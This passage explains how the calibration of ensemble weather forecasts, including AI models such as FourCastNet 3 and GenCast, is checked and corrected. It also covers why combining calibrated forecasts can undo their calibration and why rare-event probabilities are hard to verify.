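Weather services usually run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model's calculations. If 15 out of 50 forecasts show rain, the estimated chance of rain is 30%. Researchers check an ensemble's calibration by looking at where the actual outcome falls among the forecasts. In ten-day forecasts from the AI system in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the outcome fell outside the ensemble's range in 4.6% to 5.2% of cases, compared with 4% for a perfectly calibrated ensemble. Another check compares the spread of the forecasts with their typical error. The two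 roughly match for the AI model in *FourCastNet 3* (2025), while the spread of another model, GenCast, is mostly too wide, so its forecasts imply more uncertainty than they should.

Forecasts for particular places often need correction. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares an AI ensemble with a traditional one in autumn 2025. Before correction, both did worse than climatology, which gives the usual range of weather for the place and season. The researchers then fitted corrections to 60 days of past forecasts and outcomes, and little difference remained between the two systems. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026), correction improved both kinds of ensemble at every forecast length.

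Combining two calibrated forecasts can undo their calibration. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters with independent evidence each give an 80% chance of rain. Their average is 80%, but the chance of rain given both sets of evidence is about 94%. A second correction after combining forecasts can therefore help, as it did in that study.

Weather forecasters have unusually good conditions for staying calibrated. They answer the same questions every day, they learn the outcomes within days, and their forecasts don't affect the weather. A service with 1,000 weather stations collects 60,000 outcomes in 60 days, although those from nearby stations are not independent. By comparison, the Michigan hospital saw 1,345 cases of sepsis in four months, and Zillow had to wait half a year to learn what a home was worth.

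But the good record doesn't automatically extend to rare events. An ensemble of 50 forecasts can't directly give a probability between zero and 2%, so someone who acts at a threshold of 1% has to rely on a curve fitted to the forecasts. An event with a 1% chance each day happens on average less than once in a 60-day window at a given station, so recent outcomes provide little evidence about whether that part of the curve is right.
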